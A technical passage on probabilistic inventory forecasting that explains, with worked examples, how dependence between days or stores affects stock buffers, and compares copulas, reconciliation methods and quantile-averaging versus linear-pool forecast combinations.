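Suppose a shop sells either 50 or 150 units on each of two days, with equal probability. If the days are independent, the total is 100, 200 or 300 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If sales are always the same on both days, the total is 100 or 300 with equal probability. If customers stock up on one day and stay away on the other, so that exactly one day is busy, the total is always 200. Each day's own distribution, called its marginal, is the same in all three cases. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and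 colleagues (2025) prove that the same continuous marginals always allow joint distributions that differ in the probability of events spanning several periods.

Dependence between days matters even when no total is needed. If a shop restocks each day to the correct 0.95 quantile of demand, it has a 70% chance of getting through seven days without a stockout when daily demands are independent and a 95% chance when they move together perfectly.

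### Seven days of demand

Suppose daily demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and the planner wants to cover a seven-day total with probability 0.95. Each day's 0.95 quantile is 132.9, and seven of them add up to 930 units, a buffer of 230 above the expected 700.

The variance of a total is the sum of the daily variances plus twice the covariance of every pair of days. Seven days have 21 pairs. If each pair has a correlation of 0.3, the variance is

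7 × 400 + 2 × 21 × 0.3 × 400 = 7,840,

so the standard deviation is 88.5 and the right buffer is 1.645 × 88.5 = 146 units.

| Dependence between days | Standard deviation of the total | Right buffer | Coverage with a buffer of 87 | Coverage with a buffer of 230 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52.9 | 87 | 95% | above 99.99% |
| Correlation of 0.3 for every pair | 88.5 | 146 | 84% | 99.5% |
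| Move together perfectly | 140 | 230 | 73% | 95% |

The textbook formula, which multiplies the daily safety stock by √7, also gives a buffer of 87. With a correlation of 0.3, that buffer runs out more than three times as often as intended, and adding up daily quantiles gives a buffer that is 84 units too large.

The relevant correlation is between forecast errors, not between demands. A correctly predicted Saturday peak adds no error, but a forecaster who underestimates demand for a new product will probably do so all week. For the consumer goods with strongly correlated weekly errors that Fernández-Palacios and colleagues studied, the correlation between successive weeks' errors averaged 0.35 and reached 0.69. If the correlation fades geometrically with the gap between weeks, the right buffer for four weeks is 29% larger than the textbook formula gives at a correlation of 0.35 and 64% larger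 at 0.69.

Adding up quantiles can also give too little stock. *Coherence is not enough* (Hu and Kang, 2026) gives the example of two independent items that each sell one unit with probability 0.04. Both 0.95 quantiles are zero, but at least one unit sells with probability 7.8%, so the 0.95 quantile of the sum is 1. Similarly, a spare part with an independent 4% chance of selling one unit each day has a 0.95 quantile of zero every day, but holding no stock would cover demand in only 75% of weeks. For continuous demand, Hu and Kang show that the quantiles add up to the quantile of the total at every level only if the demands move together perfectly, so that all of them are always at the same quantile level.

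### Forecasting the total directly

The simplest remedy is to forecast the total directly, by training a quantile model on demand summed over each past seven-day window. These sums already reflect any dependence between the days.

The number of periods in the total must match the ordering decision. Alvo, Russo and Kanoria (2023), in *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization*, explain the rule for a shop that orders every period, has a lead time of L periods and has customers who wait when it is out of stock. An order placed now can first affect the available stock L periods later, so the stock on hand and on order must cover demand over the next L + 1 periods. The best level to order up to is the quantile of total demand over those periods at the critical ratio. With a lead time of six days, a correlation of 0.3 and a critical ratio of 0.95, the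 level in the example is 846 units, so a shop with 620 units on hand or on order should order 226.

In a test on sales data from an Ecuadorian grocery chain, with lead times of four to six weeks, Alvo and colleagues trained a neural network to forecast quantiles of the lead-time total. When customers waited for out-of-stock items, every ordering rule based on those quantiles cost at most 5% more than a benchmark that could also send stock back. These rules are less suitable when customers leave, because a lost sale does not use up stock from the next delivery. The shop then has more stock later than the rules assume, and orders too much. Alvo and colleagues cite research that only 9% to 22% of shoppers are willing to postpone a purchase when an item is out of stock.

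Direct forecasting has three main costs:

- As with direct forecasts of single periods, each length of lead time needs its own model or output, and separate models can contradict each other, for example with a five-day quantile below the four-day one.
- The forecast gives only the total. It does not show on which day the stock is likely to run out.
- The training windows overlap. Four years of weekly data contain about 205 four-week totals but only 52 that share no weeks, so the estimate of a high quantile is much less certain than the number of rows suggests.

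Fernández-Palacios and colleagues keep the company's existing forecasts and apply the idea to their errors. For each product, they add up the errors over the four weeks that each past decision controlled and fit a distribution to these sums. In a simulation of a held-out year, the full method cut average inventory by 9.9% without a statistically significant fall in the fill rate. The method also changed the service formula, the shape of the distribution and how the buffer varied with the forecast, so it's unclear how much of the reduction came from using cumulative errors.

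### Summing sample paths

With sample paths, the forecaster adds up daily demand within each simulated future, then takes the quantile of the sums. Taking quantiles first would give the daily marginals again.

*DeepAR* (2017), which introduced the Amazon network of that name, used weekly sales of 39,700 Amazon products to test how much the dependence between weeks in the simulated paths contributes. The researchers shuffled the simulated values within each week, which removed this dependence but left every weekly distribution, and therefore the one-week forecasts, unchanged. For nine-week totals, calibration became worse and the pinball loss at the 0.9 level rose by 10%. A planner should therefore check coverage on the lead-time total itself, since checking each week separately would not have revealed this problem.

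We can use one set of paths to estimate many quantities, including the total over any lead time, the highest daily demand and the first day on which stock runs out. However, simulating the paths takes a lot of computing time. If the model simulates one day at a time, 1,000 paths over seven days take 7,000 forecasts for each product in each store. Many recent pretrained models don't produce paths for this reason. Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that Amazon's developers reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts when they moved from the simulated paths of Chronos to the quantile outputs of Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2. But those quantiles alone don't determine the distribution of a weekly total.

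### Joining the marginals with a copula

A copula is a function that describes how the quantile levels of several variables occur together, separately from the distribution of each variable. Sklar's theorem, from 1959, states that for any joint distribution there is a copula C such that

P(D₁ ≤ y₁, …, Dₕ ≤ yₕ) = C(F₁(y₁), …, Fₕ(yₕ)),

where F₁ to Fₕ are the marginals. A forecaster can therefore keep the daily quantile forecasts and add the dependence afterwards. With a Gaussian copula, the steps are:

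1. Draw one normally distributed number for each day, with the chosen correlations between days, for example 0.8, 1.1 and −0.2 for the first three days.
2. Convert each number to a quantile level, here 0.79, 0.86 and 0.42.
3. Read each day's demand from that day's forecast at that level. In the example these are 116, 122 and 96 units.
4. Add up the days, repeat many times and take the quantile of the sums.

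The daily forecasts can have any shape, so a promotion day with a long upper tail can stand next to an ordinary Tuesday.

In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) reduce the dependence between periods to a single number per series, ρ, the correlation between successive values in its history. Periods k steps apart have a correlation of ρ to the power k. On a set of 4,227 daily series, their method was 3.7 times as fast as period-by-period simulation for Chronos-Bolt and 100 times as fast for TimesFM. Across several public collections, its paths were generally as good as simulated ones or better on both the CRPS and a score of the differences between periods. They attribute the gains to avoiding the errors that build up when a model simulates from its own output.

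Their evidence is weaker for stock decisions. They generated only ten paths per series, had to assume a shape for the tail above the 0.9 quantile, and did not score totals or high quantiles. Estimating ρ from demand instead of forecast errors can also make the buffer too large. If a product has a strong seasonal pattern that the forecast already captures, the estimate of ρ might be 0.9 even though the forecast errors are independent, and the seven-day buffer would be 206 units instead of 87. Estimating the correlation from the quantile levels at which past outcomes fell avoids this problem.

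The choice of copula is also an assumption. A Gaussian copula makes simultaneous extremes rare, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend a Student-t copula where very high values tend to occur together. *PathFM* (2026) avoids the separate copula step by training a network to generate complete paths.

### Uncertain lead times

When the delivery date is uncertain, the number of days in the total is random too. If daily demands are independent of each other and of the lead time, the standard deviation of lead-time demand is

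√(μL × σD² + μD² × σL²),

where μD and σD are the mean and standard deviation of daily demand, and μL and σL are those of the lead time. In the example, a lead time that averages seven days with a standard deviation of two raises the standard deviation of the total from 53 to 207 units and the 0.95 buffer from 87 to 340. For the consumer-goods company the effect was small, as supply accounted for less than 4% of the total variance.

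*Validation of Inventory models for Single-echelon Supply Chain using Discrete-event Simulation* states that the formula needs normal demand but no assumption about the distribution of the lead time. That is true of the standard deviation but not of the quantile. If the supplier takes either five or nine days with equal probability, the mean and standard deviation are again seven and two days. The formula gives a 0.95 quantile of 1,040 units, but the true value is 977. It gives a 0.8 quantile of 874 units, but the true value is 915, and 874 units cover demand only 67% of the time.

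Sample paths handle uncertain lead times easily. For each path, the forecaster draws a lead time from the supplier's record and adds up demand over that many days. With direct forecasts, the planner needs a distribution of total demand for each possible lead time and must average the probabilities, weighted by how likely each lead time is. Both methods assume that lead time and demand are independent, which is wrong if suppliers are slowest when everyone is ordering.

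### Risk pooling

The arithmetic for stores is the same as for days. Suppose a warehouse supplies 25 stores, each with normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20 over the planning period. The stores' 0.95 buffers add up to 822 units. If their demands are independent, a buffer of 164 units at the warehouse covers total demand with the same probability. Risk pooling is this saving from holding one shared buffer, in which high demand at one store offsets low demand at another. Hu and Kang give the size of the gap for normal distributions:

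sum of the quantiles − quantile of the sum = z × (sum of the standard deviations − standard deviation of the sum),

where z is the safety factor.

Weather, holidays and advertising affect all stores at once, which limits the saving. With a correlation of 0.3 between every pair of stores, the warehouse needs 471 units. Adding stores helps little, because the shared buffer cannot fall below 55% (√0.3) of the sum of the store buffers. If the stores are independent, that percentage falls towards zero as their number grows.

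Hu and Kang compared regional and national quantiles for Australian domestic tourism, using 28 quarterly forecasts for 76 regions. The sum of the regional 0.95 quantiles exceeded the 0.95 quantile of the national total by a median of 160% of the width of the national 90% interval, so the regional buffers added up to about 4.2 times the national one. The regional and national quantiles come from the same fitted normal distribution, so the result measures the difference between the two calculations, not how well either matched actual travel.

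### Probabilistic reconciliation

Companies often forecast each level of the hierarchy separately, so the store forecasts do not add up to the warehouse forecast. Reconciliation adjusts them until they agree. Point forecasts agree when they add up. Under the definition in *Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation with Kullback-Leibler Divergence Regularization* (2023), predictive distributions agree when the distribution of each aggregate equals the distribution of the sum of its parts, so their quantiles need not add up.

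*Dirichlet Proportions Model for Hierarchically Coherent Probabilistic Forecasting* (2022) summarises a 2017 method by Souhaib Ben Taieb, James Taylor and Rob Hyndman that builds the distributions from the bottom up. The method draws samples from each store's marginal distribution, reorders them with an empirical copula to copy the dependence in past data, and then adds them up. Suppose the samples are 80, 100 and 120 for store A and 50, 60 and 90 for store B. If past data had B's middle value alongside A's highest, and B's highest alongside A's middle one, the pairs are (80, 50), (120, 60) and (100, 90), with totals of 130, 180 and 190. Pairing the samples in sorted order would give 130, 160 and 210, as if demand at the two stores moved together perfectly. The method also adjusts the means using the separate forecasts for higher levels.

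Another approach draws from the joint distribution of the forecasts at all levels and adjusts each draw so that the levels add up. Suppose a draw has 110 units for store A, 90 for store B and 230 for the warehouse, which is 30 more than the stores' total. A common rule splits this difference in proportion to the forecast error variances. If those are 400, 400 and 800, the stores rise to 117.5 and 97.5 and the warehouse falls to 215. The planner then computes the quantiles at every level from the adjusted draws.

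*Probabilistic Reconciliation of Hierarchical Forecast via Bayes' Rule* (2019) instead treats the warehouse forecast as evidence about the stores and uses it to update their forecast distribution. For normal distributions, the two approaches give the same result if the adjustment uses the full covariance of the forecast errors. In tests on synthetic and real data, the Bayesian method gave more accurate probabilistic forecasts than adding up the stores.

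Forecasts in fractions of a unit are awkward for slow sellers. *Discrete forecast reconciliation* (2023) works with the probabilities of whole-number outcomes and chooses the adjustment with the best Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. The carmaker study by Nahrendorf and colleagues also keeps whole numbers, but for point forecasts. *Cross-temporal probabilistic forecast reconciliation* (2023) extends reconciliation across time periods, so that a store's daily forecasts are also consistent with the chain's monthly forecast.

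### Why reconciling quantile by quantile fails

Adjusting 0.95 quantiles until the store rows add up to the warehouse row can make correct forecasts wrong. Suppose two independent stores each have normal demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The correct 0.95 quantiles are 132.9 for each store and 246.5 for the warehouse. These distributions already agree, so reconciliation should change nothing. But the store quantiles add up to 265.8, and splitting the 19.3 difference in proportion to variance would lower each store to 128.1 and raise the warehouse to 256.2. The adjusted quantiles would then cover demand 92% of the time at each store and 97.6% at the warehouse, instead of 95%.

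Hu and Kang prove that, for every quantile level except the median, any linear adjustment that makes a hierarchy add up gives wrong quantiles for some normal distributions. They also show that unless demands move together perfectly, forcing the quantiles to add up at every quantile level must raise the expected pinball loss for at least one series. In the tourism data, adjusting the quantiles with a standard reconciliation method instead of adjusting the whole distribution changed the national 0.95 quantile by a median of 115% of the width of the 90% interval.

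A planner who receives only a table of quantiles from a software supplier should leave the rows as they are, even though they do not add up. To calculate a warehouse quantile from the store rows, the planner needs an estimate of how the stores' forecast errors move together, which can be made from past forecasts and sales.

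## Combining predictive distributions

A planner with forecasts from several models can choose one or combine them. Combining avoids relying on a single model, and the errors of different models partly cancel. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to Francis Galton, who found in 1906 that the average of 787 guesses of an ox's weight was very close to the true weight. Unlike point forecasts, which have one obvious average, predictive distributions have two, which can lead to very different stock levels.

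### Quantile averaging and probability averaging

Quantile averaging takes the mean of the forecasts' values at the same quantile level. For k forecasts with quantile functions q₁ to qₖ, the combined quantile is

q(τ) = (q₁(τ) + … + qₖ(τ)) / k.

Probability averaging, also called the linear pool, takes the mean of the probabilities that the forecasts give to the same demand level:

F(x) = (F₁(x) + … + Fₖ(x)) / k.

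On a chart with demand on the horizontal axis and cumulative probability on the vertical axis, quantile averaging averages the forecasts' curves horizontally, and probability averaging averages them vertically. The carmaker's averages of direct and recursive forecasts were quantile averages.

Schulz and Lerch (2022), in *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles*, illustrate quantile averaging with two normal forecasts that have means of 7 and 10 and a standard deviation of 1. If demand is measured in thousands of units a week, the 0.95 quantiles are 8.64 and 11.64, which average to 10.14. Averaging the quantiles at every level gives a normal distribution with a mean of 8.5 and a standard deviation of 1.

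Probability averaging gives a distribution with two peaks, at 7 and 10. The probability that demand falls between 8 and 9 is 14%, compared with 38% under quantile averaging. The variance under probability averaging is the average variance of the two forecasts plus the variance of their means, 1 + 1.5² = 3.25, so the standard deviation is 1.8. The 0.95 quantile is 11.28, because the probability of demand below that level is almost 1 in the first forecast and 0.90 in the second, which average to 0.95.

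Both combinations have a mean of 8.5. The stock buffer above that mean is 1.64 with quantile averaging and 2.78 with the pool, or 69% more. The right buffer depends on why the models disagree. They may disagree about an event, such as whether a competitor's shop will close, in which case one of them is right. Or their forecasts may scatter around the correct one because each model learned from limited data. The table gives results for both cases, with a shortage cost of 19 and a surplus cost of 1 per unit (in thousands).

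| True distribution of demand | Coverage of 10.14 | Coverage of 11.28 | Cost of stocking 10.14 | Cost of stocking 11.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two forecasts, each equally likely | 78% | 95% | 4.95 | 3.26 |
| Normal, with mean 8.5 and standard deviation 1 | 95% | 99.7% | 2.06 | 2.80 |

### When the two averages can and cannot be used

Kenneth Lichtendahl, Yael Grushka-Cockayne and Robert Winkler proved in 2013 that averaging the members' probabilities and averaging their quantiles give distributions with the same mean, the average of the members' means, and that quantile averaging never gives the larger variance. If all members belong to the same location-scale family, such as the normal distributions, the quantile average also belongs to it, and its mean and standard deviation are the averages of the members'.

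Quantile averaging can give a higher quantile than the linear pool at some levels, even though its variance is smaller. Suppose two normal forecasts both have a mean of 100, with standard deviations of 10 and 30. At the 0.95 level, quantile averaging gives 132.9 and the pool gives 138.5. At the 0.8 level, quantile averaging gives 116.8 and the pool gives 114.0. A planner with a critical ratio of 0.8 would therefore hold more stock with quantile averaging.

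For slow sellers, quantile averaging can produce impossible values. If two Poisson forecasts have means of 0.5 and 2, their 0.9 quantiles are 1 and 4 units, and the average is 2.5. Pooling the two distributions keeps demand in whole units and gives a 0.9 quantile of 3. Pooling also works for sample paths. A planner with 1,000 simulated futures from each of two models can combine all 2,000 and compute the quantile of the lead-time total. Quantile averaging has no simple equivalent for whole paths, because it treats each period separately.

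Quantile averaging is easier than pooling when the models output only a few quantiles, because the pool requires each model's full distribution. In the normal example, the pool's 0.95 quantile depended on the second forecast's 0.90 quantile and the first forecast's extreme tail. To compute the pool from only nine quantiles per model, a forecaster must interpolate between them and assume a shape beyond the highest.

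### Better than the average member, but not always the best

Suppose two models forecast 0.9 quantiles of 20 and 30 units, and the planner uses the average, 25. If demand is 26, the two forecasts have pinball losses of 5.4 and 0.4, which average 2.9, while the averaged forecast has a loss of 0.9. If demand is 35, the losses are 13.5 and 4.5, which average 9.0, and the averaged forecast also has a loss of 9.0. Pinball loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so the averaged forecast's loss can't exceed the average of the two losses. It is lower only when demand falls between the two forecasts.

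Adding up this inequality over all quantile levels shows that the CRPS of quantile averaging is no worse than the average of its members' CRPSs. Taylor and Meng (2023) prove this for a wider class of combinations in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*. The pool has the same guarantee for the CRPS but not for a single quantile, so a planner who stocks to one quantile has the guarantee only with quantile averaging. In the example with means of 7 and 10, if demand is 8, the members' pinball losses at the 0.95 level average 0.107, while the pool's loss is 0.164.

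For the pool, Krüger (2026), in *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool*, gives the exact size of the gain:

CRPS of the pool = average CRPS of the members − D,

where D measures how much the members disagree. With weights w, it is

D = Σ wᵢ × wⱼ × ∫ (Fᵢ(x) − Fⱼ(x))² dx, summed over all pairs of members.

In the example, D is 0.47 regardless of demand. If demand is 10, the two members score 2.44 and 0.23, with a mean of 1.34, so the pool scores 0.86, while quantile averaging scores 0.99. Both combinations score better than the members do on average, but much worse than the second member alone.

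Beating the best member takes similar accuracy and different errors. For two unbiased point forecasts whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, with σ₁ the smaller, an equal average has a smaller error variance than the better forecast only if

σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ < 3σ₁².

If the second model's errors are 20% larger than the first's, an equal-weight average of their forecasts has lower error variance than the first model alone only if the correlation between their errors is below 0.65. The correlation can easily be higher when both models are trained on the same sales history and features.

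### Pooling honest forecasts makes them too wide

Gneiting and Ranjan (2013) proved, for general predictive distributions, that if every member is calibrated and the members disagree, the pool is not calibrated. The pool is underconfident, meaning its distribution is wider than its errors justify. Krüger shows that the CRPS expected from the pool's width exceeds the CRPS it achieves by 2D on average, because disagreement both widens the distribution and improves its accuracy.

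Quantile averaging can also produce a forecast that is too wide, though less so than the linear pool. In one of Krüger's examples, the outcome is the sum of three independent factors, each with a variance of 1, and noise with an average variance of 1.5. Each of three forecasters observes one factor and reports the correct distribution given that factor, with an average variance of 3.5. Quantile averaging keeps the average variance at 3.5, while the linear pool raises it to 4.17. Both combinations have the same mean, and its mean squared error is only 2.83, so both are too wide.

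In simulations of this case, a single forecaster had an average CRPS of 1.05, the pool 0.96 and quantile averaging 0.95. A forecaster who observed all three factors would have scored 0.68. Averaging recovered only a small part of the forecasters' combined information because each had reasonably shrunk their forecast towards the mean to allow for the two factors they could not see. When a planner's models use different data, such as weather in one and planned promotions in another, giving one model all the data will often improve the forecast more than averaging.

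Real forecasts are often overconfident, in which case the pool's extra width helps. This probably explains why comparisons differ so much between fields. Taylor and Meng cite evidence for quantile averaging from surveys of economic forecasters and for the pool from many studies of expert judgement. Two studies of electricity prices favoured the pool and a third favoured quantile averaging, while the two methods were about equally accurate for wave heights. A planner can check past coverage first. Quantile averaging is the better starting point if the members' upper quantiles cover demand as often as they should, and the pool is better if they cover it too rarely.

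### Medians, trimming, angles and recalibration

Taking the median of the members' quantiles protects against a single extreme forecast. If five models give 0.95 quantiles of 118, 121, 124, 127 and 190 units, the average is 136 and the median is 124. With an odd number of members, taking the median of the probabilities gives the same distribution as taking the median of the quantiles. Exterior trimming also limits the influence of extremes by dropping the members with the highest and lowest means before averaging, which makes the combined distribution narrower. Interior trimming drops the central members and makes it wider.

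Taylor and Meng introduced angular combining, which draws parallel slanted lines across the chart of cumulative probabilities and, along each line, averages the points where it meets the members' curves. An angle of 0° gives quantile averaging, 90° gives the pool, and angles in between give intermediate distributions. The forecaster chooses the angle with the lowest past loss. Because the slope depends on the units of demand, Taylor and Meng first rescale the demand axis to a length of one.

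In the example with means of 7 and 10, suppose the rescaled demand axis runs from 4.7, the lowest 0.01 quantile, to 12.3, the highest 0.99 quantile. One 45° line meets the first curve at a demand of 10.52 and a probability of 0.9998, and the second at a demand of 11.28 and a probability of 0.9002. The two points average to a probability of 0.95 and a demand of 10.90, which is the combined 0.95 quantile. It lies between the 10.14 from quantile averaging and the 11.28 from the pool.

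Forecasters can also recalibrate the pool. Gneiting and Ranjan's beta-transformed pool passes its probabilities through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters the forecaster estimates from past outcomes. With both parameters equal to 2, the function is 3p² − 2p³, which turns a probability of 0.865 into 0.95, so the 0.95 quantile in the example falls from 11.28 to 10.61. Wu and Griffin's time-varying recalibration is for pools whose miscalibration changes over time.

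Taylor and Meng compared these methods on forecasts of weekly Covid deaths that many research teams had submitted to a public hub. The forecasts cover the United States, its 50 states and the District of Columbia, one to four weeks ahead, at 23 quantile levels. They estimated all parameters on past weeks only and tested the methods on 74 weekly forecast dates. In the table, the US score is twice the average pinball loss, in deaths. The last column shows the average percentage improvement over the simple pool across all 52 series.

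| Method | US score | Improvement over the pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | 949 | 0 |
| Quantile averaging | 897 | −5.0% |
| Angular averaging | 903 | +0.8% |
| Median | 914 | +1.9% |
| Pool after exterior trimming | 896 | +2.8% |
| Pool, weighted by past accuracy | 885 | +2.0% |
| Quantile averaging, weighted by past accuracy | 834 | −1.0% |
| Angular, weighted by past accuracy | 839 | +2.7% |
| Beta-transformed weighted pool | 810 | −1.4% |

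No method was best for both the national series and the average state. The beta-transformed pool was 15% better than the simple pool for the United States but worse on average. Another recalibration method changed the weighted pool's 2.0% gain to a 1.2% loss. The median, which has no parameters to estimate, was better than angular averaging with an estimated angle. A fixed angle of 67.5° would also have been better than the estimated one, gaining 1.4%, but the researchers could identify it only afterwards.

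Quantile averaging was worse than the pool at most quantile levels but better at the extreme upper ones, and angular combining was particularly strong in both tails. Yu, Taylor and Meng (2026), in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, similarly find that one average is sometimes better for the tails and the other for the centre, and they develop a combining method that adapts to the quantile level. Because the better average can depend on the level, a planner should compare the two averages by their pinball loss near the critical ratio, not by the CRPS.

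### Choosing weights

A forecaster can give better models more weight. The simplest rule, which Taylor and Meng used, makes each weight inversely proportional to the model's past loss, so models with losses of 2 and 3 receive weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The forecaster can also choose the weights that would have minimised the combined forecast's past loss. *Decision-focused linear pooling for probabilistic forecast combination*, by Stratigakos, Pineda and Morales, proposes choosing the weights that would have minimised the cost of the decisions that depend on the forecast.

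Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, arrange weighting schemes for quantiles by how flexible they are:

- A coarse scheme has one weight per model.
- A medium scheme has one weight per model and quantile level, so one model can dominate the median and another the tail.
- A fine scheme also uses the models' other quantiles, so the combined 0.95 quantile can depend on every member's median.

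The weights in each scheme can also vary with features such as the season. More flexible weights can make the quantiles cross. Suppose model A's 0.9 and 0.95 quantiles are 130 and 133, and model B's are 110 and 114. If A has a weight of 0.8 at the 0.9 level and 0.2 at the 0.95 level, the combined 0.9 quantile is 126, which is above the combined 0.95 quantile of 117.8. A coarse scheme with non-negative weights can't make the quantiles cross.

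Fakoor and colleagues tested the schemes on 34 public datasets. The most flexible one, in which a neural network sets the weights from the features, did very well overall, and its gains over the individual models were largest where the features explained much of the outcome. They suggest that simple averages can compete with complex schemes where outcomes are hard to predict, as demand for a single product in a single shop usually is.

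Quantile regression averaging, which Jakub Nowotarski and Rafał Weron proposed in 2015, uses the models' forecasts as the features of a linear quantile regression. The coefficients are the weights, and without constraints they can be negative or add up to more than one. *Combining Probabilistic Load Forecasts* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) requires them to be non-negative and add up to one. The fit is still a linear programme, and the combined quantile always lies between the lowest and highest member forecasts.

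One study combined 13 models of electricity use: five neural networks, four random forests and four boosted-tree models. It split the history into four consecutive parts, one to train the models, one to tune them, one to fit the weights and one to test the result. Fitting the weights on the training data would have favoured overfitted models. The combination's pinball loss was on average 4.39% lower than that of the best single model. However, electricity demand has long hourly records and strong regular patterns, and few retail products have as much data for estimating weights.

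### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In many studies of point forecasts, simple averages match or beat combinations with carefully estimated weights. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. It arises because the best weights often improve only slightly on a simple average, while estimating them adds error.

For two unbiased forecasts, John Bates and Clive Granger derived the best weight on the first in 1969:

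w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

Suppose two forecasts have errors with standard deviations of 10 and 11 and a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the more accurate forecast is 33/45 = 0.73, which gives a combined error variance of 96.8. Equal weights give 99.3, less than 3% higher. A forecaster who estimates the weight from n past errors adds about 96.8/n to the variance. With 20 past errors, the estimated weight has a standard error of 0.33 and the variance is 101.6, worse than with equal weights. The forecaster needs about 40 past errors to match equal weights. Weights for a 0.95 quantile need even more data, because only about one past outcome in twenty lies above a correct forecast of that quantile.

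Krüger shows that equal weights are the best possible for the pool when all members have the same expected CRPS and every pair disagrees by the same amount on average. With two members, the second requirement always holds. Equal weights do badly when one member is much better than the rest. In a simulation where one of three forecasters was about 30% more accurate than the others, that forecaster alone scored 1.01 and the equally weighted pool scored 1.09. Weights estimated from 125 past outcomes gave the pool a score of 0.98, but weights estimated from 16 outcomes gave 1.01, no better than the best forecaster alone.

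In Krüger's tests on real data, no weighting method was consistently best. One test pooled a survey and a statistical model to forecast two measures of US inflation, with weights estimated from the previous 16 quarters. Estimated weights scored better than equal weights for the current quarter (1.10 against 1.19, where lower is better) but worse a year ahead (1.76 against 1.70), and neither difference was statistically significant. A second test pooled ten exchange-rate forecasts, each based on a different window of the most recent 250 to 2,500 daily changes. Estimated weights that changed with the members' disagreement were significantly better only for the Canadian dollar, where they reduced the CRPS by 1.4%. A planner who can't decide how much sales history to use could also pool forecasts from different windows.

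### Networks that differ only in their random start

Neural network training starts from random numbers, so two runs of the same model on the same data give different forecasts. Averaging several runs reduces this variation. The runs differ by noise around a common answer, which is the second case in the table of costs above and suggests using quantile averaging.

Schulz and Lerch compared quantile averaging with the linear pool using three kinds of network. One kind outputs the parameters of a normal distribution, one a smooth quantile function and one a histogram. In each of 50 simulation runs, they trained 40 copies of each network on 6,000 observations and scored the combinations on 10,000 new ones. In their first simulation, where the true distribution was normal, quantile averaging of the networks that output a normal distribution closed up to 12.5% of the gap in CRPS between a single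 network and a perfect forecast. The linear pool closed at most 2.5%.

The pool performed better with the same networks in a second simulation, where the true distribution was skewed, so a normal distribution could not fit it. The pool's extra width may have compensated for some of this error. No combination corrected the members' miscalibration, so it helps to improve the individual models before averaging them.

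Schulz and Lerch also let the forecaster stretch and shift the quantile average with two estimated numbers, a and w:

q(τ) = a + w × (q₁(τ) + … + qₖ(τ)).

One way to combine k predictive distributions is to add the members' quantiles at each level, multiply the sum by w, and add a constant a. Setting w = 1/k and a = 0 gives the plain average. If the members' spreads all need to be 20% wider, w should be 1.2/k. That would also raise a mean of 100 to 120, so a must be −20 to keep the mean at 100. The plain average was best for networks that were already calibrated. Estimating w helped a great deal when the networks' distributions were too wide.

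Their real data were wind gusts over Germany. They trained 100 copies of each type of network for each forecast horizon and drew groups of 2 to 40 copies. For the first two types of network, the pool improved the CRPS of a single network by up to 1.6%, and quantile averaging improved it more. Estimating a and w improved the CRPS further but made the forecasts more biased, because winds were slightly weaker in the test period than in the estimation period. A retailer whose sales level is changing would have the same problem.

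Most of the gain came from the first ten networks, and using more than twenty made little difference. Schulz and Lerch warn that these results apply to copies of one model. When the members are different models or use different data, the pool's separate peaks may describe the possible outcomes better.

### Spare parts and slow sellers

Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, combined twelve standard methods on two sets of intermittent series, the 5,000 Royal Air Force parts and the 30,490 Walmart product-store series from M5. Most of these methods give only a point forecast, so the researchers added quantiles of past errors to the point forecasts to obtain quantile forecasts. They forecast 12 months ahead for the parts and 28 days ahead for Walmart.

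They compared the simple average and the median with weighted combinations, whose weights a boosted-tree model learned from thousands of series together. One version of the model set each series' weights from nine features, such as the share of periods without demand and the length of the latest run of zeros. The other used only the 66 pairwise differences between the twelve point forecasts for each series. Each quantile level had its own weights. The table shows the scaled pinball loss for the second version. The "best single" column gives the lowest loss among the twelve methods at each level, though a planner could not have known in advance which method would achieve it.

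| Data and level | Best single | Simple average | Median | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force parts, 0.75 | 0.404 | 0.629 | 0.532 | 0.400 |
| Air Force parts, 0.975 | 0.348 | 0.347 | 0.345 | 0.341 |
| Air Force parts, 0.995 | 0.183 | 0.198 | 0.199 | 0.184 |
| Walmart, 0.75 | 0.561 | 0.569 | 0.556 | 0.511 |
| Walmart, 0.975 | 0.169 | 0.168 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| Walmart, 0.995 | 0.053 | 0.057 | 0.056 | 0.045 |

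The first row shows how weak the convexity guarantee can be. The simple average of the twelve methods had a loss of 0.629, slightly below their mean loss of 0.641 but 56% above the loss of the best method. A few very poor methods raised it, including the naive forecast, which repeats the latest value and had a loss of 1.395. Yet the naive forecast was the best single method for the Air Force parts at the 0.995 level, so a weight that suits the middle of the distribution can be wrong for the tail.

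Estimated weights often fail, but learned weights worked here, probably because the model estimated one rule from thousands of series instead of separate weights from each short history. Compared with the simple average, they reduced the loss at the 0.975 level by 13% on the Walmart data and by less than 2% on the Air Force parts. The Air Force data has 84 months per part and very few orders, so there may be little for any weighting rule to learn.

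Li and colleagues did not test whether the combinations would have reduced stock or shortages, because the data include no ordering rules or costs. They also made each quantile forecast by adding a quantile of past errors to a point forecast, so the spread of the combinations does not respond to promotions or price changes.

### Ensembles with pretrained models

Pretrained models may make different errors from models trained on a retailer's own sales, which would make them useful additions to a combination. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (Yang, Cao and Liu, 2025) tests two kinds of equally weighted average on M5. The first averages versions of the same model, each specialised in the series for a store, a store and product category, or a store and department. The second averages different kinds of model.

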